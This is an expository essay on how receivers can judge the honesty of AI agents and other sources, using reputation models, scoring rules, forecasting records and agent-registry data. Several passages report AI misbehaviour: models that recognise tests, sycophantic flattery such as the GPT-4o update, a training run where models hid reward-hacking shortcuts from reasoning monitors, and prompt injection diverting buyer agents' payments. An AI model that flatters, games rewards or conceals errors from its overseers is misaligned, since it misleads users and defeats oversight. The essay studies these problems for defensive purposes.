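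Good conduct in a test is weaker evidence than bad conduct. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed case of sabotage of safety research among the four models they tested, but a model that recognised the test could produce the same result as a trustworthy one. Bad conduct is stronger evidence because a trustworthy model would be very unlikely to attack a stranger's software, whether or not it thought the stranger was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation.

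### Starting small

A receiver can begin with small stakes and raise them as the source proves reliable. Sobel found this pattern in a second version of his model, in which a lender gradually increases its loans to a borrower who may be a friend or an enemy. But an enemy who expects larger stakes has a reason to wait for them before cheating.

Hua and Watson analyse this trade-off using a model in which a manager chooses the size of a worker's project in each period. If the worker cooperates, both earn an amount that depends on the project's size. If the worker betrays the manager, the worker takes a larger sum and the relationship ends. Workers differ in how much they would gain from betrayal, and the manager can't tell which kind they have hired. With a discount factor of 0.95, a worker will cooperate indefinitely on full-sized projects if betrayal is worth no more than 20 weeks' earnings.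 This matches the honesty condition, which allows a gain of 19 weeks' earnings on top of the current week's. Any worker who would gain more will eventually betray the manager.

A worker for whom betrayal is worth 40 weeks' earnings can wait a week, earn another week's pay, and then betray the manager on a slightly larger project. Waiting is worthwhile if projects grow by more than about 2.6% a week, so the manager can get this worker to betray early only by increasing the stakes more slowly than that. At 2.6% a week, the stakes take 177 weeks to grow a hundredfold. Workers who are closer to being trustworthy take longer to screen out. If betrayal is worth only 25 weeks' earnings, the limit is about 1% a week, and the same growth takes more than eight years.

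The manager also has to stick to the plan. If a few weeks pass without a betrayal, the remaining workers are probably good ones, and the manager will want to move straight to large projects. A bad worker who foresees this will cooperate for those few weeks. Hua and Watson therefore look for plans that the manager would have no reason to change partway through. The stakes in these plans start small and rise gradually to the maximum, and some cooperation is possible whatever the mix of workers. They also cite laboratory experiments in which people built trust by starting with small stakes, including one where people were very unsure of each other's motives.

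Raising the stakes gradually takes longer than most AI models last. Over the 60 weeks or so that a model stays on sale, stakes that grow by 2.6% a week reach less than five times their starting level. A receiver who started over with each new model would never rely on any of them for much, while one who continued from the old model's level would be trusting the new model because of the old one's conduct.

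Starting small can also postpone betrayal. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, studied the reverse situation, in which a source doesn't know whether the receiver will use its information against the source's wishes. When the possible conflict is large, the best equilibrium for both sides has stakes that rise over time, because a biased receiver will behave well to keep getting information for later, larger decisions. The source doesn't want to expose a biased receiver at the start, since that would end the useful exchange. The larger the conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. In a long relationship, they can stay tiny for most of the time and then rise sharply near the end. This protects the source early on but puts most of the value into the decisions where bad behaviour is most likely.

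### Limiting what rests on one report

A receiver can also refuse to act on any single report when more than a fixed amount is at stake. Suppose the receiver in the weekly example never acts when the stakes are above 1. An enemy then gains nothing by waiting for a big week, so it lies at once. The receiver loses 1 and learns that the source is an enemy, instead of ending up 31 worse off. But it also gives up the 50 it would have gained from a friend's report in each big week. Those gains average 2.5 a week, compared with 0.95 from ordinary weeks, so the cap removes nearly three-quarters of the benefit of having a friend as a source. If the receiver planned to lift the cap after a month, an enemy would tell the truth until then.

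A cap on how much depends on any one report works better against a strategic source, which benefits from being honest, than against an enemy, which doesn't. The strategic source will keep telling the truth as long as the cap is no higher than the limit in the honesty condition. With an enemy, the cap only limits the damage it can do.

The receiver has to set the cap on stakes by what the source could gain, but usually knows only its own possible losses. A false delivery date may cost a buyer a few hundred pounds but win the supplier a contract that keeps a competitor out for years. Gains can also add up across receivers. If 1,000 people each limit themselves to stakes of 1, a source that tells them all the same lie can still gain 1,000. Widely used assistants are in this position, and no individual user can change that by being careful.

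For decisions above the cap, the receiver needs other support for the report, such as confirmation from an independent source that doesn't run on the same model. A lie by one source then works only if the other repeats it.

### Checking at random

Random inspection lets a receiver act on most reports without checking them. In *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, Lukyanov (2025) modelled a receiver who decides each period whether to trust a report or pay to check it. The source can see whether the receiver checked, and the relationship ends if a check uncovers a deception. Some receivers always check and some sources are always honest, so each side builds a reputation with the other.

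In the simplest version of the model, the lowest chance of a check that keeps a strategic source honest is (1 − δ)/δ. The honesty condition gives the same minimum when a lie gains one week's earnings and a check always uncovers it. The table applies this formula to the survival rates from the previous section, with a patience of 0.99.

| Chance of surviving each week | δ | Share of reports to check |
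|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.990 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.980 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.891 | 12.2% |
| 50% | 0.495 | More than 100% |

If a source expects to last, the receiver can deter it from lying by checking a small share of its reports afterwards. If the source has an even chance of disappearing each week, even checking every report afterwards won't deter it. The share that the receiver must check also rises with the gain from lying, until the receiver has to verify the report before acting on it.

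In Lukyanov's model, receivers check a source less as its reputation improves. This saves money, and it is safe enough there because every lie gains the source the same amount. When stakes vary, a strategic source can build a good record and wait to lie until the stakes are high and the receiver has relaxed. The Israeli reporters who checked their most trusted sources least were taking this risk. A receiver can avoid it by checking more when the stakes are higher, but then even an honest source never becomes much cheaper to use.

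Imperfect checks deter less. If a check catches only half of the lies it examines, the receiver has to check about twice as often to deter lying equally well. Keeping the results secret also weakens deterrence. Lukyanov finds that deception becomes less common as receivers publish more of the checks that found a true report, because a source then has more to gain from passing one. If no results are public, a strategic source in his model prefers to deceive in every period. A company that audits its suppliers' agents but keeps the results secret may therefore get much less honesty from its audits than one that publishes them.

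AI agents pose an added problem because they may recognise when they are being checked. A receiver can largely avoid this by choosing which reports to verify only after the agent has made them. This works for delivery dates and registration deadlines, but not for claims that nobody can practically verify, such as an agent's account of why it made a decision.

Random checks can deter rare lies but are poor at finding them. If an agent lies in one report out of 200 and the receiver checks 5% of them, the receiver has a 5% chance of catching the lie. That may be enough to deter a source that fears losing future business, but an agent that doesn't respond to the threat will usually get away with it. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one lie from an agent that lies 1% of the time, a receiver has to check 299 reports. If it checks 5% of reports, the agent will have made about 6,000 by then.

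## How scoring a source changes what it says

A receiver who checks a source's reports still has to turn the results into a score, and a source that cares about its score will adapt its reports to how they are scored. The receiver can score reports by comparing them with what happened, asking the people who used them, or comparing them with other sources' answers. Only some scoring methods make honest reporting the source's best choice.

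### Scoring reports against outcomes

Suppose a supplier's agent gives an order a 70% chance of arriving by Friday, and the order arrives on Saturday. The agent may still have been right about the odds. Judging the agent takes many such forecasts and a rule for scoring each one. A scoring rule is proper if a source can never expect a better score by reporting a probability it doesn't believe.

The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, which the US meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It equals (r − o)², where r is the reported probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A source that believes the chance is 70% and reports r can expect a score of

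0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21

The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event, which the source can't avoid. The squared term penalizes misreporting and is zero only when r is 0.7. The table compares the Brier score with a rule that looks just as reasonable, in which the penalty is the absolute difference between r and o.

| Reported chance | Expected Brier score | Expected distance |
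|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A source scores best under the distance rule by claiming to be certain, so a registry using it would reward agents for overstating their confidence.

A proper rule rewards honesty only if the source wants a good score for its own sake. A source that wants to rank first may gain by misreporting. If it believes 70% and its only rival has reported 70%, it can report 71% and expect to beat the rival 70% of the time, whenever the event happens. A source may also care about something outside the score. Reporting 20% instead of 70% on one question adds an expected penalty of 0.25 on that question, but only 0.00025 to its average over 1,000 questions. That would barely deter an agent that is exploiting its reputation.

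### AI forecasters with public records

AI agents' best records of this kind are in forecasting. In ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, models give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, they can't have seen the answers in training. By contrast, *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that papers claiming AI had beaten the best human forecasters relied on questions that were already resolved.

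In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

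The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having professional forecasters and bots answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of the best bots against a team of professionals, where zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
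| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in the last season was far too small to be statistically significant. Professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first, in a separate Metaculus contest open to the public.

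A good score doesn't show how much a source adds to what the receiver already knows. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see a recent market price for the event. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that submitting that price as the forecast would score about 70.9 on the benchmark's 0-to-100 scale, where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. But 442 of the 527 forecasters tested did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, both lower than they would have scored by copying it.

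Scores from different dates can also mislead. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed since 2024. The benchmark adjusts its scale to the difficulty of all its market questions, and those questions had become harder. A receiver who compared one agent's August score with another's April score could easily choose the worse agent.

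These records are strong evidence of skill but weaker evidence of honesty, because the forecasters had little to gain from giving a false answer to a benchmark question. The records also cover only reports that are later confirmed or refuted. An agent's advice on how to handle a dispute with a colleague, for example, has no clear outcome to score.

### Ratings from the people served

When a platform can't check an outcome, it can ask users to rate the answer. But users often do this before they know whether the answer was right, when they can already judge whether it was quick and polite and whether it matched their views.

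Suppose users are wrong about something in one conversation out of five. They approve of an answer 90% of the time if it agrees with them and 60% if it corrects them. An assistant that always agrees gets 90% approval and is right 80% of the time. One that is always right gets only 84% approval. Collecting more ratings would only measure this difference in approval more precisely.

Ratings of people have a related problem. In *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb, Where Every Stay Is Above Average* (2015), Zervas, Proserpio and Byers found that nearly 95% of properties averaged 4.5 or 5 stars out of five. Some of this may be because hosts are good, or because bad ones leave the platform. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden found another cause in an online labour market. Employers give high ratings to avoid hurting workers with low ones. As high ratings become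 normal, a middling one does more damage, so employers become even more reluctant to give it.

Raters may also fear retaliation. Until 2008, eBay sellers could answer a buyer's complaint with a negative rating of the buyer. eBay's decision to stop this produced the better information that Klein and colleagues studied. Users have less reason to pity or fear an AI agent, so they may inflate its ratings less. But agents can also be lenient when they are the raters, as in the mostly positive gossip that Ren and colleagues recorded.

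For AI models, the larger problem is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes rated a convincingly written sycophantic answer above a correct one. Ratings therefore change the agent directly, through training, even if it doesn't care about its reputation.

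In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to praise bad ideas and endorse users' doubts and anger. The company withdrew the update within days. It said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its other evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

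Experiments suggest that users prefer sycophantic assistants. Myra Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A platform that ranked assistants by ratings or repeat use would therefore rank the sycophantic one higher.

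Even training a model to be friendly can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, retrained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as answering medical questions and resisting conspiracy theories. The warmer models were especially likely to accept a user's false belief when the user sounded sad.

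A platform can reduce the effect of flattery on ratings by asking for them later, when users know how the advice turned out, or by asking narrower questions. Flattery affects the answer to "Did the order arrive on the promised date?" less than the answer to "How helpful was the agent?"

### Comparing sources with one another

A platform that can't observe outcomes can still compare what several sources report. The simplest method is to reward those who agree, but this punishes anyone with unusual information.

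Suppose buyers report whether an agent's advice was sound. Half of all agents are good and give sound advice 90% of the time, and the rest do so half the time. A buyer who gets bad advice will suspect the agent, but there is still a 57% chance that another buyer got sound advice from the same agent. If the platform pays buyers when their reports agree, this buyer can expect to earn more by reporting that the advice was sound.

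Peer prediction corrects this. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed using each person's report to forecast another person's, then scoring the forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the example, if a buyer reports bad advice, the platform forecasts a 57% chance that the next buyer will report sound advice. If the buyer reports sound advice, the forecast is 76%. A buyer who got bad advice believes that 57% is right, so a false report would worsen their expected Brier score by (0.76 − 0.57)², or about 0.04. Each buyer therefore does best by reporting honestly, provided that the others do too.

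Other arrangements are stable too. If every buyer always reports that the advice was sound, each buyer's 76% forecast always comes true, for a Brier score of 0.06 (lower is better), compared with an average of about 0.20 for honest buyers. All the buyers would therefore score better by ignoring what happened to them. People would have to coordinate to do this, but copies of one model might settle on the same answer without communicating.

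Copies also give weak confirmation when nobody is trying to deceive. Suppose a yes-or-no question has two equally likely answers, and a source is right 90% of the time. If a second source is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, their agreement raises the chance that the answer is right to about 99%. If the second source is a copy that always repeats the first answer, the chance stays at 90%, however many copies the receiver asks. If the copy repeats the first answer 80% of the time and otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy, agreement raises the chance only to 91.5%.

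Different models aren't fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. As in a newsroom, corroboration is worth most when it comes from a source that learned the fact another way. Adding sources also doesn't make up for poor ones. In Wilson's results for the summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

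### Honest advisers who avoid looking biased

Even a source that wants to help may withhold the truth to protect its reputation. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, imagined a social scientist who advises a policymaker and concludes that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policymaker may suspect her of racism and ignore her later advice. She may recommend the policy anyway so that the policymaker will listen to her in future.

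A shopping assistant run by a manufacturer could face the same problem. Suppose buyers think the assistant is equally likely to be honest or biased. An honest assistant recommends whichever product looks better and is right 90% of the time, while a biased one always recommends the manufacturer's own brand. Now suppose the manufacturer's brand is better, and buyers learn this after the assistant makes its recommendation. If the assistant recommended that brand, their estimate that it is honest falls from 50% to 47%, because a biased assistant was more likely to give that answer. If it wrongly recommended a rival, their estimate rises to 100%, because a biased assistant would never have done so.

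An honest assistant also cares about the buyer's present decision, so it will recommend the worse product only if being believed later matters more. In Morris's model, once the future matters enough, the advice conveys no information. A biased adviser also has reason to avoid the suspicious answer, and the receiver learns nothing from advice that both kinds of adviser would give whatever the facts were. A longer horizon makes an honest adviser less candid in this model, although it makes a strategic source more honest under the honesty condition.

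Receivers can make this worse by watching whom a source's reports favour. That helps them catch manipulators sooner, as the earlier example of self-serving mistakes showed, but it also gives honest sources a reason to avoid conclusions that happen to suit their operators. Receivers can reduce this pressure by considering whom a report favours only when the report is wrong. In the shopping example, a receiver who did this would no longer penalise the assistant for correctly recommending the manufacturer's brand.

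### Experts who report what people expect

*Reputational Cheap Talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that even an unbiased expert who wants to seem well informed typically won't report everything they have learned, even when receivers later see what happened. Such experts tend to lean towards what their audience already believes.

Suppose a buyer thinks a shipment has an 80% chance of arriving on time and asks an agent to check the shipping data. The agent is equally likely to be a good analyst, whose evidence is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, whose evidence is right 60% of the time, and it doesn't know which it is. The evidence points to a delay, which raises the chance of a delay from 20% to 43%.

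If the buyer believes the agent's reports, a correct one will raise the buyer's estimate that the agent is good from 50% to 60%, and a wrong one will lower it to 20%. On average, the agent's reputation would end up at 37% if it predicted a delay and 43% if it predicted an on-time arrival. The agent therefore predicts an on-time arrival, and the buyer never learns that the risk has doubled. A buyer who understands the agent's position will ignore the prediction, since the agent would have made it whatever the data showed.

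If an agent believes an event has a 43% chance of happening, asking it for a probability and paying it by the Brier score would make 43% its best report. This works only if the agent's future business depends on that score. If buyers also judge its skill by how plausible each forecast sounds, it still has a reason to stay close to what they expect.

The problem is worse when the source's advice determines whether anyone finds out the truth. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara, 2019) gives the example of an adviser who tells an investor not to fund a start-up. If the start-up gets no money, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded.

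Suppose 40% of start-ups succeed, and the same agent finds evidence in favour of one, which raises the start-up's chance of success to 67%. Recommending it would leave the agent's reputation at 47% on average. If the investor would learn the outcome either way, advising against it would leave the agent's reputation at 33%, so the agent would be honest. But if nobody would learn the outcome after the agent advised against it, the investor could judge the agent only by its advice. Most start-ups fail, so a good analyst is more likely than a poor one to find unfavourable evidence. Advising against the start-up would therefore raise the agent's reputation to 53%, so the agent would do so even though it expects the start-up to succeed.

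A better reputation can make an expert less believable when the expert's advice affects whether mistakes are discovered, which Camara calls the "Guru Effect". If an unknown critic pans a film, enough people may still see it to show that the critic was wrong. Fewer people go if the critic is famous, so the mistake is less likely to come out. As a result, a less reputed expert can sometimes give credible advice when a highly reputed one can't.

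A strong reputation can also stop people from acting on their own doubts. *Financial Experts, Asset Prices and Reputation* (Rudiger and Vigier, 2013) describes a market in which traders get private hints about whether a financial expert knows anything, and the market learns about the expert only from their trades. Once the expert's reputation is high enough, traders ignore the hints and follow the expert's reports. Their trades then reveal nothing more about the expert, so an incompetent one can keep publishing without fear of exposure. Operators that build on a highly ranked model may also ignore their own doubts if each assumes that the others would have noticed a fault.

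### Penalising an admission

A score that penalises a source for admitting a mistake or a broken rule encourages it to keep quiet. Google found a version of this in a model's training. Developers reward models for completing tasks, but a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the work properly, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. Models often mention the shortcut in the reasoning they write before answering.

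Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

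If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, for every 11 unmentioned ones at the start there were about 46 at the end. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the fall.

This was one small run, and it concerned a model's reasoning rather than its reports to users. But any source penalized for admitting errors can avoid the penalty in the same two ways, by making fewer errors or by hiding them, and hiding them is often easier. For example, a coding agent that is given less work whenever it reports a failed test can respond by writing better code or by no longer reporting failures.

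Suppose a source faces a penalty *a* for admitting an error and a penalty *c* if it is caught hiding one, which happens with probability *p*. The source does at least as well by admitting the error only if *a* ≤ *pc*. If one hidden error in five is found, the penalty for hiding has to be at least five times the penalty for admitting, and if one in 25 is found, at least 25 times. A receiver who permanently drops a source after any error, admitted or not, makes the two penalties equal, so the source will hide every error that has some chance of going unnoticed.

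Aviation separates recording an error from punishing it. US pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a safety programme run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the regulator may still record the violation. Receivers of AI agents' reports could keep admitted errors on the record, where they help to predict the next ones, but withdraw business only for errors that the agent concealed. They would also have to avoid ranking agents by how many errors each one admits, because the agents that hide the most would come first. Counting errors found through random checks gives a fairer comparison, since an agent can't lower that count by keeping quiet.

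## One agent, many names

Every penalty discussed so far depends on a bad record staying with the source that earned it. A source that can drop its name and return under a new one loses only what it must give up to make the change.

### The price of a fresh start

Suppose a fresh start costs a source c, counting both any fee and the earnings it gives up while the new name is unknown. Excluding the source can't cost it more than c, because it would start again rather than lose all its future dealings. If c is less than those dealings are worth, the honesty condition becomes

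g ≤ pc

If a source earns 1 a week, one in five of its lies is discovered, and a new name costs half a week's earnings, the threat of being caught deters only lies worth up to 0.1. For a source that can't change its name, the limit is 3.8. A source that gained 1 from a lie every week and bought a new name whenever someone caught it would spend an average of 0.1 a week on names and earn nearly twice as much as an honest source. A longer horizon wouldn't make it more honest, because it keeps its future dealings even when someone catches it.

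The temptation also grows as customers trust a source with more. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent whose reputation brings it more business, which raises both its future income and the amount it can steal. Suppose the agent earns a 5% fee on the money it handles, could take half of that money, and would have to pay 100 for a new identity. In a single period, stealing and buying a new identity earns more than the fee once the agent handles more than about 222. A fixed price for a new name therefore deters a large agent less than a small one. A large agent may still hold back because rebuilding takes time. In the model, customers give less business to a name with a short record, even if its score is good.

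### What newcomers pay

Receivers can make starting again under a new name less profitable by distrusting new names. In the example, if they ignore every new source for its first ten weeks, an agent that starts again loses at least 7.6 weeks' earnings, and the limit rises from 0.1 to about 1.5.

Friedman and Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that a community with free names can't avoid doing something like this. In their model, players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 2 and its partner loses 1. In each period, newcomers replace some of the players. If names are permanent, players can cooperate almost all the time by defecting only against those who broke the rules in the previous period. But if names are free, a player can defect and come back as a newcomer.

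The players could agree that everyone will defect forever if anyone ever defects. That deters cheating in theory, but one mistake or one malicious player would end all cooperation. A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to cooperate with established players, who often defect against them. Players are then less tempted to cheat and return under a new name, because they would have to go through this again.

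The dues reduce the average score from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players replaced each period. The average is about 0.95 if one player in ten is replaced and 0.86 if one in four is. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes.

Honest newcomers bear most of this loss. In equilibrium nobody cheats and changes names on purpose, so almost everyone penalized as a newcomer really is new. Players who stay recover some of their loss by treating later newcomers the same way, but those who leave early don't. An AI agent that an operator creates for one task would bear the full loss and recover none of it.

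Newcomers online have had to accept worse terms than established traders. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and card traders who expected the person without a reputation to send first. They also find that dues paid to established players waste less than a period of low stakes, because somebody receives the dues. For a new supplier's agent, offering a discount is therefore less wasteful than starting with tiny orders, although a discount doesn't limit what the buyer loses if the agent cheats.

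### One party posing as many

A party can also use several names at once. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many names to pose as many different parties, for example to review its own work. John Douceur showed in 2002 that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about the parties' resources and coordination.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a possible attack on an agent vetting a supplier. One agent registers many identities, which vouch for one another and build clean histories. To the vetting agent, the supplier appears to be widely used and endorsed by many independent parties, and the fake praise hides any genuine warnings.

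Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that a large class of scoring rules can't prevent this. Their result covers rules that calculate reputations from a network of who trusts whom, and by how much. It assumes that an attacker can create any number of names and any links among them, and that the rule is symmetric, meaning that a name's score depends only on its position in the network, not on whose name it is. Under these assumptions, no rule that ranks some names above others is immune to Sybil attacks.

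An attacker can copy the whole network, with an invented name in every position. A symmetric rule can't distinguish the copy from the original, so the highest-ranked invented name gets the same score as the highest-ranked real one.

This result doesn't apply to a rule that treats some parties differently from the start. If trust has to flow from someone the receiver already knows, the copied network scores nothing, because no link leads into it from that person. The attacker then has to win the trust of somebody on the receiver's side. But the receiver needs a trustworthy party to start from, and a newcomer may not have one.

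### A public registry for agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registries of AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in January 2026 to 13 May.

An agent's owner registers it in an identity registry and receives a transferable token that represents it. The token can point to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. Anyone except the owner and its authorised operators can then rate the agent in a reputation registry, with labels for what the rating measures. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found none in use on these blockchains.

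| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
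| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. The study's abstract calls the listed services live, but the percentages count services declared in the files, so fewer may have worked. About two in five of the rated agents on Base had no link to a file. Registrations have kept growing since then. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 on 26 blockchains in August. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of them but only 2% of the ratings.

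An owner can easily evade the ban on self-review by posting ratings from a second wallet (a blockchain account), paying only a transaction fee. On the Base blockchain, the median cost of pushing an agent's average rating above 90 was $0.0027, the price of one rating. Among agents with payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times as much.

One rating can also ruin a good record, because the registry accepts numbers of almost any size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Limiting the size of ratings to 100 would prevent this, but the median agent on each blockchain would still need only one extra rating of 100 to raise its average above 90.

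In the specification, the standard's designers warn against using a plain average across all reviewers as a measure of trust, and leave it to other services to decide which reviewers to believe. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the system for judging reviewers doesn't exist yet.

Evidence of real dealings would help, but between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings came with no record of a payment or task. Receivers cannot rely on the few records that exist, because nobody verifies them. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with a claimed proof of payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

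### How the study flagged reviewers

Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it, then traced that wallet's funding the same way. They flagged reviewers whose money originally came from the same source.

Grouping wallets by the source of their first funds could link people who have nothing to do with one another. Many customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may get their first funds from the same wallet. So would users of a platform that gives them a little money to get started. The study left out funding from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, but it does not mention excluding exchanges. The method can also miss an attacker who funds each wallet from a different source.

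The reviewers' behaviour suggests that much of the coordination is real. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder posted 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never made another transaction.

Coordinated reviewers raised some agents' scores and lowered others'. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the median change in score was a fall of 11 points on Ethereum and a rise of 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. Some of these reviewers may be automated services that score agents in bulk, but a buyer who counts their ratings as independent opinions will still overestimate how much evidence there is.

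### AI buyers and fake reviews

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested whether a buyer's own agent would see through false praise. In a simulated market, AI agents bought from other agents representing restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses added false claims to their descriptions, including invented credentials, such as a listing in the Michelin Guide, and invented popularity, such as 50,000 satisfied customers and a glowing quotation. The researchers also tried scare stories about competitors and prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the buyer's agent.

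Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the false credentials and reviews, though Gemini was vulnerable to the stronger form of prompt injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse. Invented credentials and popularity led the small models to pay the dishonest business more often, and prompt injection often diverted all the payments to it.

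These were 2025 models, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But the false claims were crude boasts in a seller's own advertisement, whereas a false rating in a registry can look exactly like a true one. Even a more capable buyer would need other evidence to detect it, such as who funded the reviewer.

Every model also favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. An attacker could exploit this without any reviews, because the more names it answers under, the more likely it is that one of its offers will arrive first.

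### Charging for names

An entry fee replaces newcomers' dues with an explicit price. To deter a lie worth two weeks' earnings when one lie in five is discovered, a new name must cost ten weeks' earnings. An honest source pays this once, but a cheat pays again each time it is caught. Fees also make false reviews more expensive. A thousand false ratings on Base cost about $2.70 at the median price, but they would cost more than $1,000 if each came from a new name with a $1 fee.

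It is hard to set one fee that suits everyone. Friedman and Resnick consider a community where wealthy players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. In their game, a player gains 1 by defecting once, so a fee has to reach 100 to deter the wealthy. If one player in ten leaves each period, poor players can expect to earn only about 10 in total, so they won't pay 100 to join. For AI agents, a fee high enough to deter a large company could keep out an independent developer.

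### One name per person

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a name that its holder can't replace. An intermediary checks each person's real identity and issues them at most one special name for a given community. Cryptography prevents the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. People can still use ordinary names, but others distrust those names, so anyone who plans to behave well will choose the special one. This restores almost full cooperation without charging newcomers or revealing who they are.

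Proof of personhood means showing that a name belongs to a real person who has no other name in the same system. Ford and Strauss, at MIT, proposed "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each receives one online persona. Holding the parties at the same time would make it hard to collect several personas, because a person can't attend two parties at once.

Such a credential limits how many names a person can have, but it doesn't show how well they behave. It also suits AI agents poorly, because one person may have good reasons to run hundreds of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests linking every agent to a human principal and letting others see when agents share one. A registry could then count a hundred endorsements from one person's agents as a single opinion. That would work only as long as attackers couldn't cheaply pay people to lend their identities.

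### Ratings that follow payments

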